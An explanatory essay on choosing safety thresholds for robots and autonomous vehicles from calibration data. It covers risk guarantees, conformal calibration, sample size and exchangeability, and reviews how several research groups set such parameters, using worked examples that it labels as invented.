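# Setting safety parameters in autonomous systems with calibration sets: validity, sample size and human inspection

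## What a safety parameter is and what a calibration set is for

Cars, drones and mobile robots now rely on learned models, which engineers train on large amounts of recorded or simulated data to recognise objects, predict how people will move, or choose the next action. Training sets the model's internal weights but not the handful of numbers that govern what the machine does with the model's output, such as how near an obstacle may come before the brakes act, or how uncertain a robot may be before it calls for help. A safety parameter, written λ, is one of these numbers, and it controls how cautious the system is. Engineers choose its value after training by running the system on a calibration set, usually a few dozen to a few hundred cases that were not used in training.

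Safety parameters are a type of hyperparameter, a setting of a learned system that training does not determine by itself. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, sort hyperparameters by level. Some shape the model or how it learns, and changing these requires at least some retraining. Thresholds and safety margins apply later, when the model's output is turned into a decision, so engineers can try many values on a trained model.

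### A delivery robot and its margin

A delivery robot might brake whenever its predicted distance to a pedestrian falls below λ metres. A larger λ gives fewer collisions but more needless stops, and neither extreme is usable. In the pedestrian experiments of *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), the robot reached its goal fastest under the most aggressive setting but consistently violated the safety threshold. Under the most conservative setting, it got stuck far from the crowd and never reached its goal.

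For some systems, a lower λ is the more cautious choice. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm whose model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm acts alone while its predicted uncertainty is at or below λ and otherwise asks an expert.

A rollout is one complete run of the robot, real or simulated. The designer scores each rollout with a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that records how badly it went. For the delivery robot, the loss is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss on new cases when the robot uses the margin λ. In this example, the risk is the share of all future runs that would end in a collision. Engineers cannot observe R(λ) directly, so they estimate it by running the robot on n calibration cases and averaging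 the losses. This average will be near the risk but may be above or below it.

The choice of loss determines what any later claim is about. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for steering robots through crowds, counts a violation whenever the distance to a pedestrian drops below a required clearance. Such violations are milder than collisions and presumably more frequent, so they are easier to measure but less directly what people care about. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, simulate damaged legged robots that must choose a route or decline the mission. Their loss is the share of missions on which the planner picks a route that the robot cannot reliably complete. They note that a bound on this loss does not bound falls or failed missions, and that a robot that declines every mission has zero loss. A limit on risk therefore needs a second quantity, such as needless stops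 or declined missions, because otherwise the best setting is always to decline.

The highest risk that the designer accepts is the tolerated risk, α. Suppose the engineers compare K candidate margins and end up with one of them, written λ̂. Since λ̂ depends on which calibration cases they happened to draw, an unlucky draw can lead them to a margin that is worse than it looked. The error probability δ caps the chance of that. Farzaneh and Simeone state the guarantee they want as

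P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, at most one calibration set in twenty would lead the engineers to a margin whose true collision rate exceeds 1%. The guarantee leaves a good deal open, as Farzaneh and Simeone stress: λ̂ need not be the best margin, failures still happen, and performance may differ between conditions. A robot that meets the 1% limit still collides in up to one run in a hundred, and all of those collisions might happen at the same badly lit crossing.

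A guarantee of the form above is calibration-conditional, which means it holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for the calibration set actually drawn. It is easily confused with a marginal guarantee, which is weaker because it holds only on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Lindemann and Deshmukh note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that standard conformal calibration, which sets a threshold at a ranked calibration score, gives a marginal guarantee. Iqbal and Kumar's guarantee is also marginal. When they set a 5% limit for their simulated humanoid and repeated the exercise over 20 splits of the data, the worst splits reached 5.7% for one planner and 5.8% for another, which is consistent with an average of at most 5%.

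### Tuning and certifying

Suppose the engineers run the delivery robot through the same 50 simulated crossings at each of five margins, with a tolerated risk of 10% and an error probability of 5%. The results below are invented.

| Margin λ | Runs with a collision, out of 50 | Needless stops per run | Chance of so few collisions if the true risk were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9 | 0.2 | 98% |
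| 1.0 m | 4 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 1.5 m | 1 | 1.1 | 3.4% |
| 2.0 m | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 5.0 | 0.5% |

An engineer tuning the system looks for the margin that did best on these 50 crossings. One sensible rule is to consider only the margins at which the system collided in at most 10% of them, and to choose the one with the fewest needless stops. Under this rule, the engineer chooses 1.0 m, which had four collisions (8%).

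An engineer certifying a margin wants to know whether R(λ), the risk on future crossings, is at most 10%. The last column gives the probability of seeing as few collisions as were observed, or fewer, if the true risk were exactly 10%. At 1.0 m, 43% of all sets of 50 crossings would have four collisions or fewer, so four collisions are very little evidence that the risk is below 10%. (A true risk above 10% would make such a good result rarer, which is why the calculation uses the boundary value.) At 1.5 m the figure is 3.4%, below the error probability of 5%, and the engineers could certify that margin if they had chosen it before looking at the results. But they looked at five margins, and each extra candidate increases the chance that one passes by luck. Learn then Test is a procedure that tests each candidate and corrects for the number of tests. In its simplest form, it would pass only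 2.5 m here, which causes ten times as many needless stops as the tuned margin.

A tolerated risk of 10% is far too high for a pavement, but 50 crossings are too few to support a much lower one. A robot with a true risk of 5% per crossing would complete 50 crossings without a collision 7.7% of the time.

Farzaneh and Simeone show the same gap on real data, with a simple classifier in place of a robot. They randomly split a dataset into training and calibration parts many times. Each time, they chose one setting by grid search (taking the candidate with the lowest average loss on the calibration cases) and another by a statistically valid rule with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. They then measured the risk of both settings on separate test data. The setting chosen by the valid rule exceeded the tolerated risk in no more than a tenth of the repetitions. The one chosen by grid search exceeded it considerably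 more often, because the lowest average among many candidates is partly luck.

Tuning is still useful. Farzaneh and Simeone let any search method supply the list of candidates and apply the test only to that list. If several settings pass, engineers can choose the one that works best. Liu and colleagues, for example, choose the certified threshold with the fewest requests to the expert.

### Four uses of data

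Engineers use data in four ways when building such a system. They train the model, tune settings for good performance, certify that the risk of a setting is at most α, and test the finished system. Each use needs separate cases because a choice tends to look better on the cases used to make it than on new ones. A margin picked because it led to few collisions on 50 crossings will tend to look good on those same 50 crossings, even if it performs badly elsewhere.

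For each robot type, Iqbal and Kumar use 200 simulated robots for fitting and tuning, a separate 100 for calibration and another 100 for testing. Other researchers separate their data less strictly, though they usually disclose this. *TRACE* (2026), a system for robots that follow a moving target, tuned a risk gate on 20% of a set of diagnostic episodes and checked it on the other 80% before the final evaluation, but one of its risk predictors was trained on the same released episodes that supplied the evaluation. Liu and colleagues reserve a block of demonstrations for calibration, but they used five preliminary runs on demonstrations from that block to help place their ten candidate thresholds. This probably matters little, since the runs affected only where the candidates lie, but using demonstrations from outside the block would have removed the doubt.

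Readers cannot tell from the word "calibration" alone which use an author has in mind. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, describe a robot that learns on real hardware and hands control to a recovery behaviour when predicted danger, or the uncertainty of that prediction, crosses a threshold. They calibrated the thresholds on held-out data to reduce unsafe events, but they claim no formal guarantee that none will occur. The make-up of a set also limits what it can certify. If the delivery robot's engineers deliberately gathered 25 crossings with a collision and 25 without, they could not use the set to estimate how often collisions occur in use, because they chose the proportion of collisions themselves.

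A final test after certification checks the software and the assumptions behind the certificate, but its result needs careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues met their target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task suite. In the twelfth, they measured 78.9% against a target of 80%, and they suggest that the limited number of evaluation runs may explain the shortfall. That seems right to me, because with about 1,000 runs, chance alone typically moves a measured success rate near 80% by more than one percentage point.

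### Why the numbers come late and the sets are small

Engineers set these numbers after training partly because a full training run of a large model is too expensive to repeat for every candidate margin. The right amount of caution also depends on the finished model's errors, which its own scores may not reflect accurately. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that a classifier's stated confidence may be arbitrarily wrong, and use about 500 fresh cases to assess the classifier reliably. The tolerated risk can also change from one job to the next. Iqbal and Kumar give the example of a robot that must meet a stricter limit near people than on a survey, and they adapt to a new limit by recalibrating the margin without changing the predictor.

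Five hundred informative encounters between a robot and a pedestrian are harder to collect than five hundred images. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare in driving that most recorded data contain almost no information about them. By their figures, which are several years old, human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. Near misses also matter, because they include the cases in which caution worked.

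Real runs also take time and sometimes damage hardware. Shithil and Liu note that learning on a physical robot can mean long sessions with a person watching, resetting the scene and stepping in. In Iqbal and Kumar's simulation, trying every hazardous terrain four times produced roughly 16 to 18 falls per robot. Few laboratories would accept that many from a real humanoid. More runs are needed when the safety parameter changes behaviour, because a recording made at one margin does not show what would have happened at another. If the delivery robot brakes earlier, for example, the pedestrian may walk on or step aside, and the rest of the encounter differs. Liu and colleagues therefore run every calibration case at every candidate threshold. With 200 cases (n = 200) and 10 thresholds (K = 10), that comes to 2,000 complete rollouts.

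Someone then has to label the outcomes. A force sensor can register a hard contact, but a person often has to judge whether a stop was needless or a pass was uncomfortably close. A calibration set also goes out of date when the system's behaviour changes. When Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the arm's memory of demonstrations, the arm behaves differently even though the model's weights stay the same, so they collect new calibration runs after every such update.

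### When calibration cases can stand in for new ones

To apply a result from the calibration cases to a new case, the engineers have to assume that the new case is of the same kind. They usually assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. For example, if the 50 calibration crossings and tomorrow's crossing are exchangeable and their records are shuffled, an observer who examines the records has no better than a 1 in 51 chance of picking out tomorrow's. Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable, and many authors assume such draws instead.

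The delivery robot meets the condition if the engineers draw its calibration scenes at random from the routes, hours and seasons in which it will work, and the new scene comes from the same pool. It fails the condition if they calibrate in summer and deploy in snow. In snow, the robot needs a longer distance to stop, pedestrians walk differently and wear bulkier clothes, and an observer could easily tell the new scene from the calibration scenes. Such a difference between the cases met in deployment and those used for calibration is called distribution shift. A margin of 1.5 m that passed every test in July may be too short in January. More summer scenes would make the estimate of summer risk more precise, but the risk in snow would still be unknown.

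Exchangeability can also fail within a calibration set, even a large one. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) builds its calibration cases by running several episodes in a simulator of human walkers and cutting them into short stretches with a sliding window. Neighbouring stretches of one episode share the same people and much of the same motion, so a thousand stretches from twenty episodes may provide little more information about a new episode than twenty cases would.

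Iqbal and Kumar state in advance where their guarantee applies. They assume exchangeability between their 100 calibration robots and a new robot from the same simulated population, in which robots have up to three weakened joints, an added load and reduced grip. They also simulated missions that combine the terrains in new ways and 80 four-legged robots with damage beyond that range, and they say the guarantee covers neither.

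## How safety parameters are set in current research systems

Iqbal and Kumar set their margin using a rule that comes with a guarantee. Five other research groups used methods for which they claim no bound on risk. Their systems range from a robot arm that inserts USB connectors to a program that edits driving videos. Several groups searched a list of candidate values, one worked from a budget, and one began by watching the system drive.

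### Thresholds that trigger a second mechanism

Shithil and Liu trained a robot arm that switches to a recovery behaviour, learned from human demonstrations, when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty of that prediction reaches a threshold. Lower thresholds make the arm more cautious. The uncertainty is high when the training data contained few situations like the current one.

Shithil and Liu set the two thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts for each of three tasks. They tried pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones, excluding pairs that would accept or reject almost every action. The risk and uncertainty thresholds were 0.44 and 0.56 for pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, and 0.65 and 0.45 for the USB task. The thresholds then stayed fixed while the robot learned. Shithil and Liu give no formula for the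 best separation, so readers cannot tell how the researchers weighed false alarms against missed dangers.

The 100 USB rollouts contain up to 12,000 actions, though far fewer independent cases. Collecting fifty failures takes effort that some other monitors don't require, because their thresholds are set from successful runs alone. On separate USB runs under familiar conditions, the miss rate was 18% and the false alarm rate 14%. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, the miss rate rose to 43%.

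They also moved both thresholds by 20% and repeated the evaluation. The success rate changed by less than 8% on the block task, 9% on a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, and 5% on the USB task. They conclude that the system does not rely on a narrow choice of thresholds, and for task success that is a fair reading. But they report no count of unsafe events for this check, and another of their experiments suggests that success and safety can come apart. When they took away the uncertainty threshold and let predicted risk alone trigger a recovery, success on the block task fell only from 81% to 77%, while unsafe events during training rose from 154 to 234. Someone looking at success alone would have seen a small change and missed a 52% rise in unsafe events. (On the USB task, success did give a warning: it fell from 83% to 66% as unsafe events rose from 15 to 32.)

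An uncertainty threshold can also determine when a system does extra computation. *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, the type of model that controls the arm in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Each time the robot plans, the model generates four short sequences of movements from different random starting points, and the system measures how far they disagree about where the hand should go. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system enlarges the relevant part of the image and plans again. The threshold is not a safety alarm, although a designer could use the same signal to call for human help.

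Cui and colleagues set the threshold on demonstrations held out of training, but they do not say how many. At each planning step in these demonstrations, they measured how much the closer look reduced the error in the planned movement. They wanted the threshold with the largest expected reduction, with a closer look at no more than about 30% of steps. In practice, they started at the 70th percentile of the uncertainty scores, which 30% of steps exceed, and adjusted it according to the measured benefit. Because the scores depend on how each robot's movements are scaled, they set one threshold per type of robot and used it for all that robot's tasks.

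The budget probably influences the threshold more than any other part of this rule. Lowering the threshold makes the system take a closer look at more steps, and as long as that helps at those added steps on average, only the budget stops the threshold from falling further. The adjustment matters if a closer look sometimes does harm, which can happen when the system enlarges the wrong region. Cui and colleagues report that the system still takes a closer look at roughly 30% of steps, so the adjustment was presumably small.

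A trigger budget is a sensible way to limit computation. The closer looks and extra candidate plans raise total computation to an estimated 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the original model. But a trigger budget would be a poor way to set a danger alarm, because it fixes how often the alarm sounds regardless of how much danger there is. If 40% of steps on a difficult job were dangerous, an alarm limited to 30% of steps would miss at least a quarter of the dangerous ones. If only 1% were dangerous, at least 29 out of 30 alarms would be false if the alarm sounded at 30% of steps.

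### Guidance strength chosen from a short list

Some planners have no alarm and are instead steered away from hazards while they produce a plan. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a usable trajectory remains. Botteghi, Califano and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add two objectives to this process. At each step, the planner draws the next version of the plan from a distribution centred on

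μ + Σ(η₁∇V + η₂∇log p).

Here μ is the centre that the planner would use without guidance, and Σ is the variance of the noise at that step. V is the predicted reward of the plan, p is the probability that a learned classifier assigns to the plan being safe, and ∇ marks the direction in which each quantity rises fastest. η₁ and η₂ are guidance strengths. The safety classifier has little influence when η₂ is small, but can push the plan towards movements unlike any in the training data when η₂ is very large.

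Botteghi and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-joint arm whose tip must reach a target. To choose η₁, the strength of the push towards reward, they tried five values on 100 random targets.

| Guidance strength η₁ | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 |
| 0.0005 | 0.58 |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 |

Botteghi and colleagues kept a strength of 0.001. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two best values is √(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.069. The gap is 0.07, or about one standard error, and two equally good settings would differ by at least that much in nearly a third of comparisons. Even if all five strengths had the same true success rate, the results would vary this much or more about one time in ten, so chance could explain the whole table. They may have used the same 100 targets for every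 strength, in which case comparing the results target by target might separate the settings better, but they report only the totals.

The planner's main result is the same 0.65, which they compare with 0.57 for a standard reinforcement learning method. Because they chose 0.001 on these same runs, the 0.65 is probably a little too high.

They report less about η₂, the strength of the push towards safety. They list four candidate values (0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and mark 5 as their choice, but give no results for the other three. To show that the safety guidance works, they present pictures of example trajectories in which the arm enters a forbidden circle without the guidance and stays out with it. They do not report how often it enters the circle over many runs. The classifier learned from labels based on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a safe region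 if every action satisfies it. A planner that is only nudged towards plans the classifier rates as safe may still break the condition, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### From watching rollouts to searching settings

An older paper, *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), describes both ways of choosing safety parameters for the same planner. It presents STRIVE, a program that alters recorded traffic until a given driving planner has a collision. To test STRIVE, the researchers wrote a simple rule-based planner. Five times a second, this planner estimates the probability of a collision for each path it could take, rules out paths whose probability exceeds a limit, and takes the remaining path that covers the most distance. The limit is a safety parameter, as are the planner's maximum speed and acceleration.

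Rempe and colleagues set the planner's default values by watching rollouts on a small subset of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The sentence describing this gives neither the number of rollouts nor a scoring rule. They also used visual inspection to balance the scenario generator's objectives, looking at a small set of the scenes it produced. Visual inspection was a reasonable starting point for a planner that served mainly as a test subject.

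They later tuned the planner by running 432 combinations of settings through 800 ordinary eight-second scenes and keeping the combination with the lowest collision rate, breaking ties in favour of gentler acceleration. This took 345,600 rollouts, or 768 hours of simulated driving, far more than anyone could watch. The tuned planner collided in 4.6% of held-out ordinary scenes. That is close to the best it could do, since choosing separate settings for every scene would still have left 3.2%. Some collisions are unavoidable because the recorded cars do not react to the planner.

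The tuned planner did much worse on the dangerous scenes that STRIVE had generated, colliding in 68.6% of them even after Rempe and colleagues excluded the scenes in which every combination of settings failed. A high rate is unsurprising because the generator had searched for scenes in which this planner would fail. When they added dangerous scenes to the tuning set and tuned the planner again, collisions fell to 51.4% in dangerous scenes but rose to 6.0% in ordinary ones. The planner and the rule for choosing settings were the same, so the change came from the cases in the calibration set. Rempe and colleagues concluded that one group of settings could not serve both kinds of traffic. They added a second group for dangerous situations and trained a classifier to switch between the two, which resulted in collision rates of 54.3% in dangerous scenes and 4.6% in ordinary ones.

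The comparison starts from the tuned planner, so these figures do not measure how much the search improved on the settings chosen by eye. With its default settings, the planner had collided in only 1.2% of another group of unaltered scenes. Because the two rates come from different scenes, they do not show that tuning made the planner worse.

### A program that checks each result

A program can also take over inspecting the behaviour and correcting the settings. *LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) edits recorded driving videos according to written instructions, such as making a car change lanes. The edited videos are meant for training and testing driving systems, and the program does not steer a real vehicle. A diffusion model produces new paths for the cars, and fixed checks then test whether each path matches the instruction, leaves the road or causes a collision.

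If a check finds that a car did not follow the instruction, the program raises the weight that ties the path to the instruction. If the car collides or leaves the road, the program adds an objective against that fault and adjusts its weight. It keeps the paths that passed and uses them to guide the next attempt. The program stops when every check passes or after five rounds. Each edit gets its own guidance strengths, so the program does not use a calibration set.

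He and colleagues tested this loop on 70 instructions, most of them harder than those in their main evaluation because they involve several cars at once. The loop reduced the number of results containing a collision from 25 (36%) to 16 (23%). The number that followed the instruction without colliding or leaving the road rose from 24 to 36, but nearly half of the results were still faulty.

Fixed checks are more repeatable than watching rollouts, because anyone can rerun them and get the same result. But a path that passes has met the checks only in this one scene. Passing doesn't give a collision rate for future scenes, which testing a setting on a calibration set could provide. This matters little for video editing, because a user can throw away a bad result. The whole step also takes about a minute and a half per edit, whereas a moving car would have a fraction of a second and would need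 a safe fallback if the last attempt failed.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases, with a separate row for each way a group set its parameters. The cases show that some researchers set safety parameters by eye, by budget or by searching short lists, but not how common each practice is. The table cannot include cases where researchers did not report how they chose a threshold.

| Source | Parameter | Calibration cases | Selection rule | What the authors claim |
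|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu | Risk and uncertainty thresholds for starting a recovery | 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts per task | Best separation of safe and unsafe actions | Fewer unsafe events than other methods; success changes by less than 9% when the thresholds move by 20% |
| Cui and colleagues | Uncertainty threshold for a closer look | Held-out demonstrations, number not given | 70th percentile, then adjusted by measured benefit | Higher task success for 1.4 to 1.6 times the computation |
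| Botteghi and colleagues | Strength of guidance towards reward | 100 random targets | Highest success among five values | 65% success, measured on the runs used for the choice |
| Botteghi and colleagues | Strength of guidance towards safety | Not reported | One of four values, no results given | Example trajectories avoid the forbidden region |
| Rempe and colleagues, defaults | Collision-probability limit, maximum speed and acceleration | Small subset of nuScenes | Watching rollouts | None; a starting point |
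| Rempe and colleagues, tuned | The same settings | 800 ordinary scenes | Lowest collision rate among 432 combinations | 4.6% collisions on held-out ordinary scenes |
| He and colleagues | Weights for following instructions, avoiding collisions and staying on the road | None; set anew for each edit | Change weights after a failed check, up to five rounds | Collisions fall from 36% to 23% of 70 test edits |

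Only Shithil and Liu, and Rempe and colleagues in their later tuning, chose a setting by scoring safety on a calibration set whose size they reported. Both groups then tested their systems on separate cases, which many tuning exercises don't do.

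## Setting one threshold from ranked scores

Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs per task to look for thresholds that separated safe actions from unsafe ones. They could have applied conformal calibration to the same runs to set a threshold that misses a new failure with probability at most 5%, provided the robot's behaviour stays fixed and its future failures resemble the recorded ones. The method works with any score, but a score from a poor model leads to many false alarms.

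### The procedure

Suppose the delivery robot sounds an alarm and brakes whenever it predicts that a pedestrian will come within λ metres. The engineers call a scene dangerous if the pedestrian would come within half a metre of a robot that did not brake. They want the robot to miss at most 5% of dangerous scenes, so α = 0.05. They then set λ in five steps.

1. They collect n dangerous scenes that they did not use in training, for example by running a simulator with the alarm switched off.
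2. They score each scene by the closest distance that the robot's model predicted beforehand. A high score means that the scene looked safe.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. They compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. They set λ to the k-th smallest score. The alarm sounds in any new scene whose score is at or below λ.

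The engineers need only one recording of each scene to test every value of λ. They check whether the alarm would have sounded before the danger, which does not depend on what the pedestrian does after the robot brakes. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only whether the warning comes in time, and a robot that warns in time can still hit someone.

### Why the guarantee holds

If a new dangerous scene is exchangeable with the n calibration scenes, all orders of the n + 1 scenes are equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).

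The robot misses the new scene only if its score is above the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score must then be in position k + 1 or later, and there are n + 1 − k such positions. Therefore

P(miss) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The last step follows because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Equal scores can only lower the probability of a miss, since the alarm also sounds when the new score equals λ. The proof holds for any score distribution and any level of prediction accuracy, but the engineers must fix the scoring method and α before they look at the calibration scores.

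With too few scenes, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. For 18 scenes and α = 0.05, k is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 scores. No finite threshold then has the guarantee, so the robot has to sound the alarm in every scene. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by adding an infinite score to the list, so that rank n + 1 gives an infinite threshold. A finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 19 scenes for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

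Engineers with fewer scenes can do slightly better than a permanent alarm by adding chance to the rule. With ten scenes, they could sound the alarm at random 45% of the time and otherwise use the highest score as the threshold. The probability of a miss would be 0.55 × 1/11 = 5%, but at least 45% of safe scenes would also set off the alarm. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a rule uses only the order of the scores and limits misses to α for every possible distribution, its false alarm rate with n scenes is at least 1 − (n + 1)α, or 45% in this example. The paper also conjectures that the same limit applies to all rules.

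### Thirty dangerous scenes

Suppose the engineers have 30 dangerous scenes. The rank is k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈29.45⌉ = 30, so λ, the robot's alarm level, is the highest of the 30 scores. It comes from a single scene, the one that looked safest beforehand. In the invented results below, the model predicted a clearance of 3.1 m for that scene, but a child ran out from behind a parked van.

| Rank used | Threshold λ | Chance of missing a new dangerous scene | Safe scenes with a false alarm |
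|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.4 m | 4/31 = 12.9% | 9% |
| 28 | 1.6 m | 3/31 = 9.7% | 12% |
| 29 | 1.9 m | 2/31 = 6.5% | 17% |
| 30 | 3.1 m | 1/31 = 3.2% | 44% |

At rank 30, the expected miss rate is at most 1/31 (about 3.2%), which is below the 5% limit. However, the system raises false alarms in 44% of safe scenes. Rank 29 would cut that to 17%, but its expected miss rate, 6.5%, is above the limit. If the engineers switched to rank 29 because rank 30 gave too many false alarms, even the 6.5% would no longer be guaranteed, because they would have chosen the rank after seeing the scores.

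Collecting nine more scenes would be a better remedy. For any n from 19 to 38, the threshold is the highest score. With n = 39 the rank is 38, so the threshold becomes the second-highest score and a single odd scene no longer determines it. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about 1.5/α − 1 dangerous cases, or 29 for a 5% limit, and found that this was enough for a low false alarm rate in practice. That number would not have been enough for the robot in this example, because its model was badly wrong about one scene.

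Conformal calibration can support a 5% limit with only 30 scenes because its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits the miss rate averaged over calibration sets. The true miss rate of the 3.1 m threshold may be well above or below the average of 1/31. Thirty scenes are too few to rule out a rate above 5%, since an alarm with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would still catch all 30 in 0.95³⁰ = 21% of calibration sets.

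### Driver alerts and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a driver alert system and on a robot that picks up objects. For driving, they used the nuScenes dataset and a larger public collection of about 16,000 scenes from Lyft. An existing model, Trajectron++, predicted how other road users would move. The score was the predicted distance to the other road user, adjusted so that one directly ahead counted as closer than one to the side. They took only one recorded path from each scene to keep the cases exchangeable.

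For grasping, they used DexNet, a collection of simulated attempts to pick up objects with a two-fingered gripper. A neural network scored each grasp by its predicted probability of success. A miss was a failed grasp that triggered no warning. In every experiment, they repeated the calibration over 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

| Data | Cases used to set the threshold | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False alarm rate |
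|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 50–70 unsafe scenes | 5%, and other values | Within 1–2 percentage points of the target | Well below 1% |
| Lyft | About 50 unsafe scenes | 2% to 10% | Within 1–2 percentage points of the target | Plotted, no figure given |
| DexNet | Failed grasps, number not given | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| DexNet | Failed grasps, number not given | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The very low false alarm rate on nuScenes could be quite different for the events a driver would want an alarm for. Of the 105 scenes in the calibration split, 50 to 70 counted as unsafe, which is about half to two thirds of ordinary traffic scenes. A driver would want an alarm for much rarer events, which are harder to predict and harder to collect.

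In the grasping experiment, Luo and colleagues also replaced the predicted probability with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, as expected from the proof. A random score cannot distinguish good grasps from bad ones, so an alarm that catches 95% of the failures also sounds for about 95% of the successes. Mixing smaller amounts of noise into the real scores raised the false alarm rate by less. A guaranteed miss rate therefore does not show that an alarm is useful, and the false alarm rate has to be measured as well.

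Since the threshold depends only on unsafe cases, the engineers can collect as many as they like without distorting the result. For the delivery robot, 25 crossings with a collision would be enough for a 5% limit on misses, provided they are typical of the collisions it will face. If the engineers staged all 25 with adults walking across an empty road, the limit would not cover children who run out from behind vans.

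### One driver and a fleet

The guarantee applies to each new dangerous scene separately. Each one must be exchangeable with the calibration scenes, but the new scenes may depend on one another. Luo and colleagues give the example of several moments from one drive. Each moment may be typical of driving in general, but they all share the same road, weather and traffic, so an alarm that misses one may be more likely to miss the next.

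Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will probably face no more than one collision and wants to know the chance of a warning before it. It matters more to a company with thousands of cars. If its cars meet 1,000 dangerous scenes, each with a 1/31 chance of a miss, the expected number of misses is about 32, whether or not the misses are related. But if they are related, the company could have almost none for months and then hundreds on one foggy evening. The company also uses the same threshold in every car, so an unlucky calibration set affects the whole fleet.

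They also looked for signs of such clustering in the Lyft data. Over the 100 random splits, the variance of the miss rate was below 0.003 for every target, which they describe as very low. For a target of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so splits commonly missed 2% or 10% of the unsafe scenes. Independent misses would vary about as much with about 50 unsafe scenes for calibration, so the result is not a sign of clustering. But they had drawn only one path per scene and shuffled the scenes at random, which removes most of the dependence that a fleet operator would worry about.

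### Which error the calibration cases limit

The proof limits errors only on the kind of case used for calibration. Calibrating on dangerous scenes limits misses but not false alarms. Engineers can also calibrate on successful runs, by scoring each run for how risky it looked and setting the alarm threshold at the k-th smallest score. On average, the alarm then sounds in at most a share α of new successful runs, but nothing limits the share of failures it misses.

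Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones, and many monitors for robot arms rely on them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a monitor that needs no recorded failures and raises an alarm when a robot's successive plans are inconsistent with one another. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train their monitor on both failed and successful runs but set its thresholds on successful runs alone, using 20 to 50 per setting. The monitor computes one risk score from the current camera image and another from the predicted result of the next movement, and it raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

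At a target of 15% for each score, the monitor gave the following results with two different models controlling a simulated arm.

| Model controlling the arm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 21 of 75 (28%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| π₀ | 3 of 90 (3%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The target does not apply to the combined alarm. Liu, Qing and colleagues point out that if each score caused false alarms in at most 15% of successful runs, the two together could cause them in up to 30%. The calibration does not limit the miss rates in the right-hand column, which are fairly low because of the quality of the scores.

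SAFE-LSTM, an older monitor in the same comparison, had much higher miss rates. It is a classifier that uses the internal signals of the arm's control model, and it missed about 63 of the 75 OpenVLA failures on average across five false alarm targets from 5% to 25%. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the accuracy that Liu, Qing and colleagues report, was about 11%, below the average target of 15%. An operator who checked only the calibrated false alarm rate would have been satisfied with the monitor despite these misses.

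Liu, Qing and colleagues claim no exact guarantee for false alarms either, because they use ordinary percentiles of the calibration scores instead of the rank k. The difference matters most in their smallest sets. For a plate-stacking task they had 20 successful runs and used about 70% of them, or 14, to set the final height of the threshold. At their strictest target, α = 0.05, the formula gives k = 15, which is more than the 14 scores they had, so no finite threshold would have carried a guarantee.

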